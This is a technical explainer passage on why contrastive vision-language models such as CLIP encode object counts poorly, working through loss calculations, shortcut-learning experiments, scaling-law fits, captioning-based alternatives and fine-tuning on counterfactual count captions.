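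Web pictures vary much more than rendered spheres, so a model may need many more of them to learn the same number. The generators also received only the number as input, with no other words. Rarity could well explain part of the trouble with nine or ten objects, but it is a less convincing explanation for the overall weakness, because models trained on LAION-2B had tens of millions of counts to learn from.

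## Why does the contrastive loss let a model ignore numbers that captions do state?

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* argues that the number in a caption seldom helps a model distinguish that caption from the others in the batch, because nouns and kinds of object are more useful for matching captions to pictures. If only one caption in the batch mentions dogs in a yard, the model can pick it without counting the dogs. That would explain why models learn so little about number from tens of millions of captions with counts. Kamath and colleagues blame what captions leave out. They present their account as a complement to the hypothesis that contrastive training is too easy, which they credit to other researchers.

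### What the number is worth in one batch

Take a photograph of three dogs in a batch of 32,768 pairs, with a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allows. Suppose that the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.15 with every other caption. (These similarities are invented.) The loss for choosing this photograph's caption is then

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.30/0.01}}{e^{0.30/0.01}+32{,}767\,e^{0.15/0.01}}=\log\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-15}\right)\approx 0.010.$$

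The model already gives the true caption a probability of 99%. Since the loss can't fall below zero, learning to count, or learning anything else, could reduce it by at most 0.010 here.

Picking one caption out of 32,768 takes 15 bits of information, because 32,768 is 2 to the power of 15. A number from two to ten supplies at most 3.2 bits, and less in practice because most stated counts are "two". If the nouns and the scene already supply 15 bits, the model can pick the right caption without using the number.

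Now replace one of the wrong captions with "six dogs playing in the yard". A model that ignores number gives this caption a similarity of 0.30 too, and the loss becomes

$$\log\left(2+32{,}766\,e^{-15}\right)\approx 0.698,$$

which is slightly more than $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. The model splits its probability evenly between "three dogs" and "six dogs". Telling them apart would save about 0.69, roughly 70 times the entire loss in the batch without the extra caption.

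The loss gradient is also much larger for such a caption. The derivative of the loss with respect to the similarity $s_j$ of a wrong caption is $p_j/\tau$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The "six dogs" caption has a probability of about one half and each ordinary wrong caption has about 0.00000015, so the gradient that lowers the similarity of "six dogs" is about 3.3 million times as large.

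Even then, a small response to number is enough to make the loss low. If the similarity of "six dogs" falls below that of "three dogs" by a margin $m$, the loss is about $\log(1+e^{-m/0.01}+0.01)$, which is 0.32 for a margin of 0.01, 0.06 for 0.03 and 0.02 for 0.05. Once the margin reaches a few hundredths, the loss is so low that training does little to widen it further.

### How often near-duplicates meet

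A near-duplicate is a caption that fits the picture as well as the true caption, except that it gives the wrong number. If a batch contains $K$ near-duplicates, a model that ignores number has a loss of about $\log(1+K)$, not counting the 0.01 from the other captions. A model that used number perfectly would avoid that loss.

If 1.7% of captions state a count, as Kamath and colleagues estimate for LAION-2B, a batch of 32,768 contains about 557 of them. Let $r$ be the chance that one of these is a near-duplicate of another. A caption with a count then meets $\lambda=556r$ near-duplicates on average. When pairs enter batches at random, $K$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the expected saving is

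$$E[\log(1+K)]=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}\log(1+k)\approx\lambda\ln 2\quad\text{for small }\lambda.$$

The last column of the table spreads this saving over all pairs, including the 98.3% whose captions state no count.

| Chance that another counting caption is a near-duplicate | Near-duplicates per batch ($\lambda$) | Expected saving per counting caption | Expected saving per pair |
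|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 56 | 10 | 2.35 | 0.040 |
| 1 in 560 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0097 |
| 1 in 5,600 | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 56,000 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.00012 |

The chance of a near-duplicate in the batch must vary widely between captions. A shop listing for "two dining chairs" has many near-duplicates on the web, while "Photo of seven pubs in Paddington" probably has none. For captions in the lower rows, the saving is proportional to $\lambda$, so doubling the batch size doubles it. Counterfactual captions increase it far more, because they guarantee a near-duplicate.

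Captions that are only similar count for much less than near-duplicates. If a caption with the wrong number scores $d$ below the true one for some other reason, such as a different setting, it has only $e^{-d/0.01}$ times the weight of a near-duplicate, or 0.14 for a gap of 0.02 and 0.007 for a gap of 0.05. "Six dogs on a beach" may therefore do almost nothing to train a model to count the dogs in a yard.

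The table probably understates the value of number, though, because it covers only half of the loss. The other half trains the model to pick the right picture for each caption. Any picture of dogs in a yard shows some number of dogs, even if its caption just says "dogs in the yard". So the model has to distinguish the picture for "three dogs playing in the yard" from pictures of two dogs and of six, and near-duplicate pictures should be much more common than near-duplicate captions.

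The example also assumes that the nouns and scene are enough to put the true caption well ahead of the others. If it led by only 0.10 instead of 0.15, the loss would be 0.91 even without a near-duplicate. Anything that raised the lead by 0.01 would then reduce the loss by 0.47. Number could do that, but so could any other detail in the caption, and many of those are easier to see. Vague captions surely produce small leads quite often, so I'd treat 0.010 as the loss for an easy picture, not a typical one.

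Even if only 1% of the 34 million counting captions in LAION-2B shared a batch with a near-duplicate, that would happen about 340,000 times in each pass through the data. The argument in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* therefore holds as a claim about relative strength. Training does push a model to learn number, but much more weakly than it pushes the model to learn other things.

### Vectors that have to suit any caption

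The image encoder doesn't take the caption as input, so its vector has to suit whatever caption the picture is likely to have. A picture contains far more than its caption mentions, and Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, trace CLIP's preference for objects to this "information imbalance". They argue that the encoder does best by strongly representing what captions usually mention and giving a smaller scale or fewer dimensions to what they mention less often. The image-text similarity then falls only a little when a caption leaves those details out.

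They tested this on images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They trained five models on the same kind of images but different captions. Each model's captions always mentioned one particular factor, plus another chosen at random. Each model's vectors depended most on the factor that its captions always mentioned. The effect was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as their explanation predicts, because a text encoder receives the whole caption.

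Schrodi and colleagues conclude that the preference for objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the picture shows it. Overall word frequency did not explain the preference, since the attribute words on their list occur more often in LAION-2B than the object words, yet most models favour objects.

If that carries over to number, it helps explain why models can neglect number despite LAION-2B's 34 million counts. The total would matter less than the share of pictures of several objects whose captions count them, and reporting bias lowers that share. But people often leave out colours too, and CLIP handles colours and other attributes better than counts, so how often captions mention number is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

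A rough calculation shows how encoding rarely mentioned information can raise the loss overall. If a model gives number a component of length 0.2 in every picture vector, everything else must shrink by 2% to keep the vector's total length at 1. In the earlier example, the lead of a true caption that states no number falls from 0.150 to 0.147, and the loss rises by 0.0035. A true caption that does state the number, and has a matching component of its own, gains a larger lead, and the loss falls by 0.0095. Weighted by the shares of the two kinds of caption, 98.3% and 1.7%, the increase is about 20 times the decrease. Near-duplicates reverse this result only when a caption that states the number meets at least 0.3 of them per batch on average.

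That calculation assumes that storing number leaves less of the vector for features that help with matching, which need not be true. With a similarity of only 0.30, a large part of the picture's vector does nothing to match the caption, and a model could store the number there without weakening the match. There is also reason not to read too much into a preference for objects. Across 98 contrastive models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with a weaker preference for objects weren't clearly better at recognising attributes, and that models that improved on objects tended to improve on attributes as well.

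### Which shared factors survive in theory

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves what an ideal pair of encoders would represent, assuming that hidden factors generate each picture and its text. "Content" factors have the same value in both. "Style" factors also influence both, but random changes can make their values differ. The remaining factors influence only the picture or only the text.

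Their theorem says that encoders which minimise an idealised form of the contrastive loss recover the content factors, up to an invertible recoding, and nothing else. It relies on these assumptions:

- All the factors vary continuously, and smooth, invertible functions turn them into pictures and texts.
- The number of wrong pairs in the loss approaches infinity, and the encoders reach the lowest possible loss.
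- Each encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors.

Object number fits this scheme badly because it takes only whole values, and captions state it so unreliably that it is closer to style than to content. CLIP's embedding also has 512 dimensions, and nobody chose that size to match a list of content factors. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that CLIP discards number.

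The experiments in the same paper are more informative because Daunhawer and colleagues varied the size of the embedding. They rendered scenes with one coloured object and generated a text for each. Every text accurately gave the object's shape and position, and named its colour from a randomly chosen palette, so the same shade could have different names. Embeddings with at least three or four dimensions encoded shape and position well. Larger embeddings also encoded colour, partly because an object's colour depended on its position. Embeddings of every size mostly left out the object's rotation, the background colour and the position of the spotlight, which the texts never mentioned.

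By analogy, 512 dimensions should leave room for a factor that captions share only loosely, such as number. The analogy is imperfect because every text in the experiment named a colour, but most web captions don't give a number.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* proves that the ideal encoders depend only on factors that captions neither omit nor alter. A probe may still predict an excluded factor if that factor is correlated with an included one. The proof again relies on strict assumptions: the factors are continuous, all captions omit the same ones, and the embedding has one dimension for each factor that remains. It also uses a simplified loss, whose minimum can differ from that of the loss used in practice.

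This theorem predicts that embeddings lose number if captions never state it, even if more captions of the same kind are collected, and keep it if captions always state it correctly. The theorem doesn't cover web captions, most of which omit number while the rest include it.

It is also too strict to apply literally to altered factors. The ideal encoders drop a factor even if only one caption in a thousand gets it wrong, because encoding it would keep some true pairs from matching exactly. Web captions sometimes name the wrong object, yet CLIP still recognises objects well. A real model evidently tolerates some mismatch when a factor is useful, and the question is how much it tolerates for number.

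The paper's experiments broadly support this. In simulations with independent factors, a small network predicted the stated factors almost perfectly from the embeddings ($R^2$ near 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all ($R^2$ near 0). When the factors depended on each other, it could partly predict some omitted ones. Similarly, a probe might recover part of the count from an embedding that represents only area and scene.

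### Digits that crowd out the picture

These theorems describe the lowest possible loss, but a model in training may learn whatever lowers the loss most easily. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied this in models trained on pictures alone, where a true pair is two altered copies of the same picture. They added extra information that both copies shared, such as a handwritten digit laid over a photograph or a random number in extra image channels. A few bits of this easily learned information could weaken or completely prevent the learning of other features. In pictures of two digits of different sizes, the larger digit hindered learning of the smaller one.

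Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with captions in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They used Flickr30k and COCO, two photograph collections with five captions per photograph. They gave every photograph its own code number, laid it over the top of the picture in handwritten digits, and appended it to the photograph's captions. One caption about a baseball player ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". The captions kept their full original text, so a model could learn to match both the codes and the content.

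They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They then tested retrieval, which means finding a picture's captions among all the captions in the test set, or the picture that belongs to a caption. With the codes present, both models scored perfectly. The table shows their scores on pictures and captions without codes, averaged over three training runs. The total is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often a right answer is in the top one, five or ten results in each direction, so the maximum is 600.

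| Model and test set | Caption ranked first, trained without codes | Caption ranked first, trained with codes | Total, trained without codes | Total, trained with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 363.8 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned practically nothing that it could use without the codes. CLIP did worse than it had before any fine-tuning.

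When Bleeker and colleagues added numeric codes to only the pictures or only the captions, CLIP's scores stayed the same and VSE++'s fell slightly at most. The codes did harm only when they helped to match a picture with its caption, so the harm did not come simply from covering part of the picture.

The harm also grew with the amount of information in the codes. In another series of runs, Bleeker and colleagues drew each code at random from a limited range. Giving every pair the same code made no difference to CLIP, but the more codes there were, the worse both models did when tested without them. This is as expected from the loss, because with $2^n$ codes in a batch of $N$ pairs, about $N/2^n$ captions share any given code, and the model needs content only to tell those captions apart.

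In counting, the nouns and scene would correspond to the experiment's codes, and number to the neglected content. This is an inference, since Bleeker and colleagues didn't test counting. Nouns are also less dependable than the codes, because two captions in a batch can share them, so one would expect a model to learn number weakly, whereas VSE++ learned almost nothing about the photographs. Numbers printed in pictures may also keep a model from learning to count, since the models in the experiment learned to match the codes perfectly.

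CLIP was fine-tuned on pictures that all had codes and then tested on pictures without them, so its scores may have fallen because the model produced poor vectors when something it relied on was missing. We also can't tell from retrieval scores whether CLIP's image vectors lost the content or the comparison with captions stopped using it, but a linear probe on the fine-tuned vectors could distinguish the two.

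An additional loss recovered some of the missing content. Bleeker and colleagues trained VSE++ to reconstruct, from its vector for each caption, the vector that a separate text-only model gives the same caption. A caption vector that encoded only the code would fail at this. With the codes still present, the total on Flickr30k rose from 3.4 to 274.6. VSE++ could therefore learn content alongside the codes, but the contrastive loss alone had not made it do so.

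### Not requiring number and removing it

The claim that the contrastive loss does not require a model to represent number is easily confused with the claim that the loss removes number. The second claim implies that a model that represented number would have a higher loss than one that didn't.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any single feature of the data, one encoder that ignores the feature and another that distinguishes its values can both reach the lowest possible loss. If this applies to number, a model can keep or drop number and still reach the lowest possible loss. The result is idealised, since it lets the encoder be practically any mathematical function, and it does not show which encoder training would find.

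The same paper gives an example of when the loss forces the encoder to use features it could otherwise ignore. If the true pair and all the wrong ones have the same shape, shape can't identify the true pair, so the encoder has to use colour or texture. Similarly, in a batch of near-duplicates with the same nouns and scenes, only the number can identify the true pair.

Bleeker and colleagues make the stronger claim, stated as a theorem, that when a picture has several captions, contrastive training will always suppress what is specific to one of them. For example, "three dogs in the yard" and "dogs playing outside" could both describe the same photograph, and according to the theorem, the photograph's vector would lose the "three" when training used the second caption. But they assume that each training step reduces the picture's vector to the minimum needed for the current caption. They acknowledge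 that the loss has no explicit term that compresses the vector, and they rely on earlier findings that models drop features anyway. Training also returns to the first caption later, and a vector that kept what both captions describe would match both.

There is therefore much stronger theoretical support for saying that the contrastive loss does not require a model to encode number than for saying that the loss removes it. The loss removes number only under special conditions, such as when the embedding has no spare dimensions or when encoding number takes space from features that captions mention more often. A model may still lose number in practice because training tends to settle on easy features once they are sufficient, but that is a finding about training, not a property of the loss's minimum.

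If the loss doesn't determine whether a model keeps number, that must depend on other factors, such as the initial weights, the architecture, the data and the temperature. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites an earlier finding that temperature affects which features a contrastive model learns and which it suppresses. A lower temperature gives more weight to the wrong captions most similar to the true one, so it should favour learning number whenever near-duplicates are present. Models with the same loss could therefore differ widely in how well they match numbers. Two OpenCLIP models of the same size did so on CountBench, although their training data also differed.

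## Do larger models, more data or other training objectives keep number better?

Larger contrastive models trained on more data do better on CountBench, but they improve so slowly with scale that scaling alone looks like a poor remedy. It is less clear whether a different training objective would help, because the most carefully matched comparison measured general question answering rather than counting, and the comparisons that did measure counting changed several other things along with the objective.

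### Thirty-two models on one curve

Kamath and colleagues ran their shortened CountBench on 32 OpenCLIP models. The models came in five sizes and had trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion image-text pairs from LAION, processing 3, 13 or 34 billion examples in total. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the compute used to train it.

More compute lowered the error on counting but not on spatial relations or on inferring what happened before or after a picture, and the error on captions containing "not" stayed near 87%. On ImageNet, by contrast, error fell steeply with compute. The trends were the same for model size and data size separately. By the study's estimate, matching people on counting would take several orders of magnitude more compute.

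One proposed explanation for counting's advantage is that captions mention counts more often than they mention the other three skills. An estimated 1.7% of LAION-2B captions state a count, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for each of the others. These figures are consistent with the explanation, but the comparison covers only four skills, which also differ in ways other than frequency.

A larger training set also doesn't change the contents of a batch much. If the batch size and the share of captions with counts stay the same, a batch contains about as many near-duplicates of a given caption as before. More data helps by supplying more varied pictures, and longer training helps by supplying more batches.

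### What the fitted curve can and cannot predict

Scaling laws of this kind usually take the form of a power law, $E=aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is the error, $C$ the compute, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Such a curve never reaches zero, so it gives no finite amount of compute at which a model would match the annotators' 100%. One has to choose a target short of that. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 has an error of 40%, and cutting it to 5% means dividing it by 8, which multiplies the compute by

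$$m=8^{1/b}.$$

The compute needed to reach a given error rate depends heavily on the slope, which is how much the error falls with each tenfold increase in compute. Three invented slopes show this for a model that must cut its error to one eighth. If each tenfold increase halves the error, the model needs 1,000 times as much compute. If each cuts the error by 30%, it needs about 680,000 times as much, and if the cut is only 20%, about two billion times. A small mistake in the slope can therefore change the forecast from a large but achievable increase to an impossible one.

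A power law must also fail for small enough models, because it predicts errors above 88.9%, the error rate of random guessing. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that scaling laws are a hypothesis and could break down at much larger scales, but they still describe their fits as proving that scale alone can't overcome reporting bias. The fits support only the weaker claim that models of this kind, trained on captions of this kind, improve slowly over the range tested.

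The 32 models can't cover all 45 combinations of five sizes, three collections and three training lengths. The largest models are a slight exception to the pattern, since ViT-g/14 and ViT-H/14 scored no higher than the smaller ViT-L/14.

Test pictures in the training data are a more serious problem. The smallest collection is a fifth the size of LAION-400M, the source of CountBench, so it probably contains fewer of them. Larger models also tend to memorise more. Some of the improvement with scale could therefore come from memorising these test pictures, and ruling that out would require testing the same 32 models on new pictures.

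Al-Tahan and colleagues were more pessimistic about scale after testing 59 models, some trained on 12.8 billion examples. Larger models and more data improved many abilities but did little for reasoning and relations. Even the best models struggled with counting and with recognising the handwritten digits in MNIST, which much simpler networks can do. This doesn't contradict the fits, because an ability can improve with scale and still be poor in the largest model available. Where scale helped little, the team found better data and training objectives designed for the task more promising.

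### Captions translated from other languages

Captions by people who speak other languages can add different information, not just more of it. The Chinese captions that Berger and colleagues studied contained numbers far more often than the English ones. However, the OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model whose training data included translated captions scored 23.3%, while the standard ViT-B/32 scored 43.4%.

Adding translated captions led to a drop of 20 points, about seven times its standard error. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. But if translated captions left out counts just as English ones do, adding them should have made little difference, so the drop needs another explanation.

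The two models may have trained on different amounts of data or on different pictures, and translation may have garbled some numbers. If the standard model's training data contained more of the test pictures, that alone could give it an advantage. A fair test would compare two models trained for equally long on pictures from the same source, one with the translations and one without. Until someone reports that comparison on a counting test, the result is weak evidence on whether other languages supply the missing numbers.

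### Larger encoders with readable counts that captions miss

CountBench scores depend on both what the image encoder captures and how well captions pick it out, and scale may affect the two differently. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured both for three of OpenAI's CLIP models using CLEVR Counts, a test of counting objects in computer-rendered scenes. They repeated the measurements after fine-tuning the image encoders to resemble DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without captions.

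| CLIP image encoder | Matching captions | Linear probe | Matching captions, after fine-tuning | Linear probe, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 21.2% | 23.7% | 21.3% | 24.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 19.4% | 41.3% | 21.1% | 49.7% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 20.1% | 53.1% | 20.9% | 55.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy more than doubles from the smallest encoder to the largest, while caption matching stays at about 20%. The other evidence on where CLIP loses the number lacked this comparison. In the two larger models, the probe counts much more accurately from the image features than caption matching does, so a good part of the failure comes from how the models match images to text.

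Resolution seems to matter as well as size. The last two encoders have the same architecture, but the probe does 12 points better with the one that takes images 336 pixels wide than with the one that takes them 224 pixels wide. ViT-L/14 differs from ViT-B/16 in several ways, including smaller patches and a longer feature vector, which gives the probe more inputs.

The probe may be detecting area instead of number, and its scores vary in ways that are hard to explain. On a companion test about the distance between objects, accuracy falls from 31.2% for ViT-B/16 to 23.0% for ViT-L/14, so a larger encoder doesn't always make a property easier to decode.

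The flat caption scores are hard to reconcile with OpenCLIP's 16-point gain from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 on CountBench. Perhaps larger models matched images to captions better under OpenCLIP's training but not under OpenAI's. Or OpenCLIP's gain may have come partly from familiar pictures, an advantage that rendered scenes lack. Running OpenCLIP on CLEVR Counts would help decide between these explanations.

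### Borrowing similarity from a model trained without captions

The fine-tuning in the last two columns used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures and no text. Let $f$ be the CLIP image encoder during training, $f_0$ a copy of the original and $g$ the DINOv2 encoder. For random pictures $x$ and $x'$, Gong and colleagues minimise

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(k_1(f(x),f(x'))-k_2(g(x),g(x'))\big)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

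where $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure the similarity of two vectors and $w$ sets the balance between the terms. The left-hand term makes two pictures about as similar for CLIP as they are for DINOv2. The other keeps each picture's vector close to where it was, so that existing captions still match it.

If DINOv2 separates three cubes from six more clearly than CLIP does, this loss pushes CLIP's vectors for the two scenes apart. But the loss doesn't depend on the direction in which "three" and "six" differ in the text encoder, which stays frozen. Counts should therefore become easier for a probe to read, with little improvement in caption matching. ViT-L/14 fit this prediction, gaining 8.4 points on the probe and 1.7 on caption matching. The other two models gained much less.

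So a model trained only on images can provide information useful for counting that this CLIP encoder either lacked or encoded in a form that was harder to extract. This doesn't show that contrastive training caused the shortfall, because DINOv2 differs from CLIP in its training images as well as its training method, and some of the gain may come from extra training on ImageNet.

Gong and colleagues also put the fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on TallyQA, the dataset of counting questions. With nothing else changed, the score stayed at 60.39% for the 224-pixel encoder and fell from 61.45% to 61.25% for the 336-pixel one. When they also fine-tuned the language model, the 224-pixel score was 59.87% with the new encoder and 57.19% with the original, both below the starting point. The 336-pixel score was 62.21% with the new encoder and 61.91% with the original. The better probe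 score on CLEVR thus came with almost no improvement in answering questions about ordinary photographs.

*Open-world Text-specified Object Counting* compares encoders more directly. It trained the same kind of counting system on top of four frozen image encoders. Users show the system a few cropped examples of the object to count. Three of the encoders came from CLIP models, and the fourth was trained on ImageNet and then trained to reconstruct missing patches of pictures.

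| Frozen encoder | Patch grid | Average error on FSC-147 | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch reconstruction | 24 × 24 | 14.93 | 94.38 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 24 × 24 | 22.72 | 96.34 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 24.96 | 91.64 |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 12 × 12 | 26.96 | 100.31 |

The patch-reconstruction encoder has the lowest average error, lower even than the CLIP encoder with an equally fine grid. CLIP ViT-B/16 has the lowest root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. A few pictures with thousands of objects can dominate that measure, so the average error is probably the better guide to typical pictures.

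The patch-reconstruction encoder's earlier training on FSC-147 pictures could account for much of its lead. When CLIP ViT-B/16 was also trained on FSC-147, in a version of the system that takes a description of the object instead of cropped examples, its error fell from 37.37 to 15.88, close to the patch-reconstruction encoder's 14.93. CLIP learned from marked objects and the other encoder from unlabelled pictures, but both were trained on the kind of picture used in the test.

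The frozen ViT-B/16 also did much better with cropped examples (24.96) than with descriptions (37.37). Part of this gap may arise because the crops show how large the object is and the training procedures differed somewhat. Still, an encoder whose patches fail to match a word may support counting well enough when the object is specified another way.

### Predicting the caption word by word

Captioning is a more natural rival to contrastive training because it can use exactly the same pairs. A captioning model has an image encoder and a decoder that predicts the caption one word piece at a time. For a caption $w_1,\dots,w_T$, its loss is

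$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\text{picture}).$$

When a decoder is trained to generate the caption "three dogs playing in the yard", the loss includes a separate term for the word "three". A wrong prediction for that word increases the loss even if no other caption in the batch mentions dogs.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all counts in captions are "two", a quarter are "three", an eighth are "four", and so on, with "nine" and "ten" equally rare. A decoder trained on these captions but given no information about the number of objects would have an average loss of at least 1.38 per number word, in the same units as the contrastive loss. Reading the number correctly every time would reduce that loss to zero. Encoding number would reduce a contrastive loss by as much only if every batch contained about three near-duplicates of each caption.

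That calculation doesn't establish that captioning models learn number well. They must also predict brand names, adjectives and everything else in the caption, which all compete for the encoder's capacity. A model can also predict a number from earlier words instead of the image, as when "a pair of" comes before "two".

In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive models with captioning models. They trained both kinds on the same billion English image-text pairs from the web, for nine billion examples each, with nearly equal compute and model size. Their best captioning model, CapPa, predicts all the words of a caption at once in three-quarters of its training examples. In those examples it can't rely on earlier words, so it has to predict each word from the picture.

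They froze the image encoders and trained new decoders on top to answer questions. The last column gives OpenAI's original CLIP for comparison.

| Test | CapPa, B/16 | Contrastive, B/16 | CapPa, L/14 | Contrastive, L/14 | OpenAI's CLIP, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 68.3 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| GQA (general questions) | 55.7 | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 |
| OCR-VQA (questions about printed text) | 62.2 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 61.3 | 64.1 |

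CapPa's encoders do slightly better on the general questions in VQAv2 and GQA, and clearly better on printed text. VQAv2 and GQA mix many kinds of question, so CapPa's lead on them might come from reading or recognising colours rather than from counting.

Changing the training data can matter almost as much as changing the objective. OpenAI's CLIP has the same objective as the retrained contrastive model but was trained on different data and more examples, and it scores 1.9 points higher on VQAv2. CapPa outscores the retrained model by 2.4 points.

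Captioning models that kept their original decoders were much better than contrastive models at telling a true caption from a subtly wrong one. On SugarCrepe, which tests this, the smaller CapPa model chose correctly 83.1% of the time when the wrong caption swapped parts of the true one, compared with 63.2% for the matched contrastive model. When the wrong caption added a plausible but false detail, the scores were 99.1% and 81.9%.

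These models differ in architecture as well as objective, though. The contrastive model averages its patch features into one vector before comparing image and text, while the captioning decoder has access to all the patch features each time it predicts a word. If averaging loses information about the count, a captioning model would have an advantage with number even if both encoders had learned the same features.

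The choice of probe also affects how the encoders compare. With a linear probe on ImageNet, the captioning encoders score lower than the contrastive one, but the gap almost disappears with a probe that learns which patches to attend to. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that contrastive training makes averaged features easy to separate linearly because the model uses them that way during training. A linear probe for number could put a captioning encoder at the same disadvantage.

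Captioning models are also slow for search, because they have to score every caption afresh for every picture. Tschannen and colleagues avoided this by freezing the image encoder trained on captioning and training a text encoder to match it contrastively. The image features keep what they gained from captioning, but this training pushes the text encoder to align number words with them no more strongly than CLIP's does.

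CoCa, which trains with both contrastive and captioning losses, did far better than CLIP on the controlled counting tests. The captioning loss may not be the reason, because SigLIP, which doesn't use one, picked the right captions in VisMin's counting items about as often as CoCa. Differences in data or scale could explain both results.

### Language models on top of image encoders

Generative vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's features to a language model, show how much counting those features can support. Kamath and colleagues tested several of these models, all from 2023 or 2024, on the CountBench pictures on which OpenCLIP had scored between 43% and 64%.

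| Generative model | Score on 507 CountBench pictures |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.9% |
| Molmo 7B-O | 77.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 83.8% |
| Qwen-VL-7B-Chat | 84.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.8% |
| Six closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.4% to 92.3% |

These models answered a direct question with a number in a given range, because all of them did better that way than with multiple choice. Their scores aren't strictly comparable with OpenCLIP's, which come from matching captions.

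Having a language model isn't enough to keep number, since both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored well below OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 on it. The 13-billion-parameter version got only eight more pictures right than the 7-billion-parameter version, a difference that could be due to chance, although it scored 61.7% on spatial relations compared with the smaller version's 37.6%.

According to Gong and colleagues, both LLaVA and Qwen-VL use CLIP's image encoder or a variant of it, yet their scores differ by 37 points. An encoder that was first trained contrastively can therefore support accurate counting of two to ten objects in clear pictures. We can't tell from the scores whether the original features already contained the number. If Qwen-VL's encoder stayed frozen, those features are enough for a score of at least 84.6%. If its developers trained the encoder further, that training may have added some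 of the information.

Molmo's lead over LLaVA-1.5 has too many possible causes to isolate one. Its training text includes true counts nearly three times as often as LLaVA-1.5's. Molmo was also trained on TallyQA and on giving the coordinates of objects, which is close to practising counting. The two systems may also have different language models and image encoders. Training the same system twice on Molmo's data, once with a frozen CLIP encoder and once with a trainable encoder, would help show what the contrastive encoder contributes.

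Newer generative models still make many counting mistakes except on easy pictures of a few objects. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found strong results on some basic counting tasks but large gaps on the hardest ones. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,600 rendered videos, each showing 5 to 50 cubes or spheres. No model gave the exact number for more than 27.6% of the videos.

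This is a much harder test than CountBench. The numbers are larger, the models received only ten frames per video, and in 83% of the videos at least one object leaves the view as the camera turns. Every model also gave certain numbers more often than others, and accuracy peaked at those numbers and was far lower at their neighbours. Chapus and colleagues attribute the weakness to image encoders trained on captions that contain little information about number. But a language model that defaults to familiar numbers could produce the same peaks even if its encoder had represented every cube.

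## How does fine-tuning with counterfactual captions teach CLIP to count?

CLIP can get much better at matching numbers without any change to its size or architecture. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* reports that CLIP ViT-B/32's CountBench score rose from 31.67% to 75.93% after fine-tuning on captions that state a correct count, each paired with a counterfactual caption. Tests with parts of the method removed help show how much of the weakness comes from the captions and how much from the loss.

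### About 200,000 checked captions

The training images came from different web collections than CountBench's but had to pass the same automatic filter, which compares the number word in the caption with an object detector's count. Captions with "two" passed about a thousand times as often as captions with "ten".

To reduce this imbalance, the team sampled about 37,000 pairs for each number from two to six. For the larger numbers, they kept every pair that passed, from about 7,000 for "seven" down to about 1,500 for "ten". Mestha and colleagues put the total at roughly 200,000.

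Without balancing, a model could have lowered its loss while ignoring the pictures. The method draws the wrong number at random, so in pairs where one caption says "two" and the other says "ten", "two" would be the true number about a thousand times as often as "ten". A model that always preferred "two" would be right for 99.9% of these pairs.

Some of this bias remains, because "two" is still about 25 times as common as "ten" in the balanced set. If "eight" has about 4,000 pairs and "nine" about 2,500, a model could choose correctly for about 71% of the training pictures by always picking the more common number, compared with 50% in a perfectly balanced set. Training therefore still favours small numbers when a picture is unclear, which lowers accuracy on CountBench, where all nine numbers are equally common. The fine-tuned ViT-L/14 is less accurate on some of the higher numbers, and the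 preprint of *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* attributes this to their scarcity in training.

### The counting loss

The method adds a second loss to CLIP's usual one:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{count}}.$$

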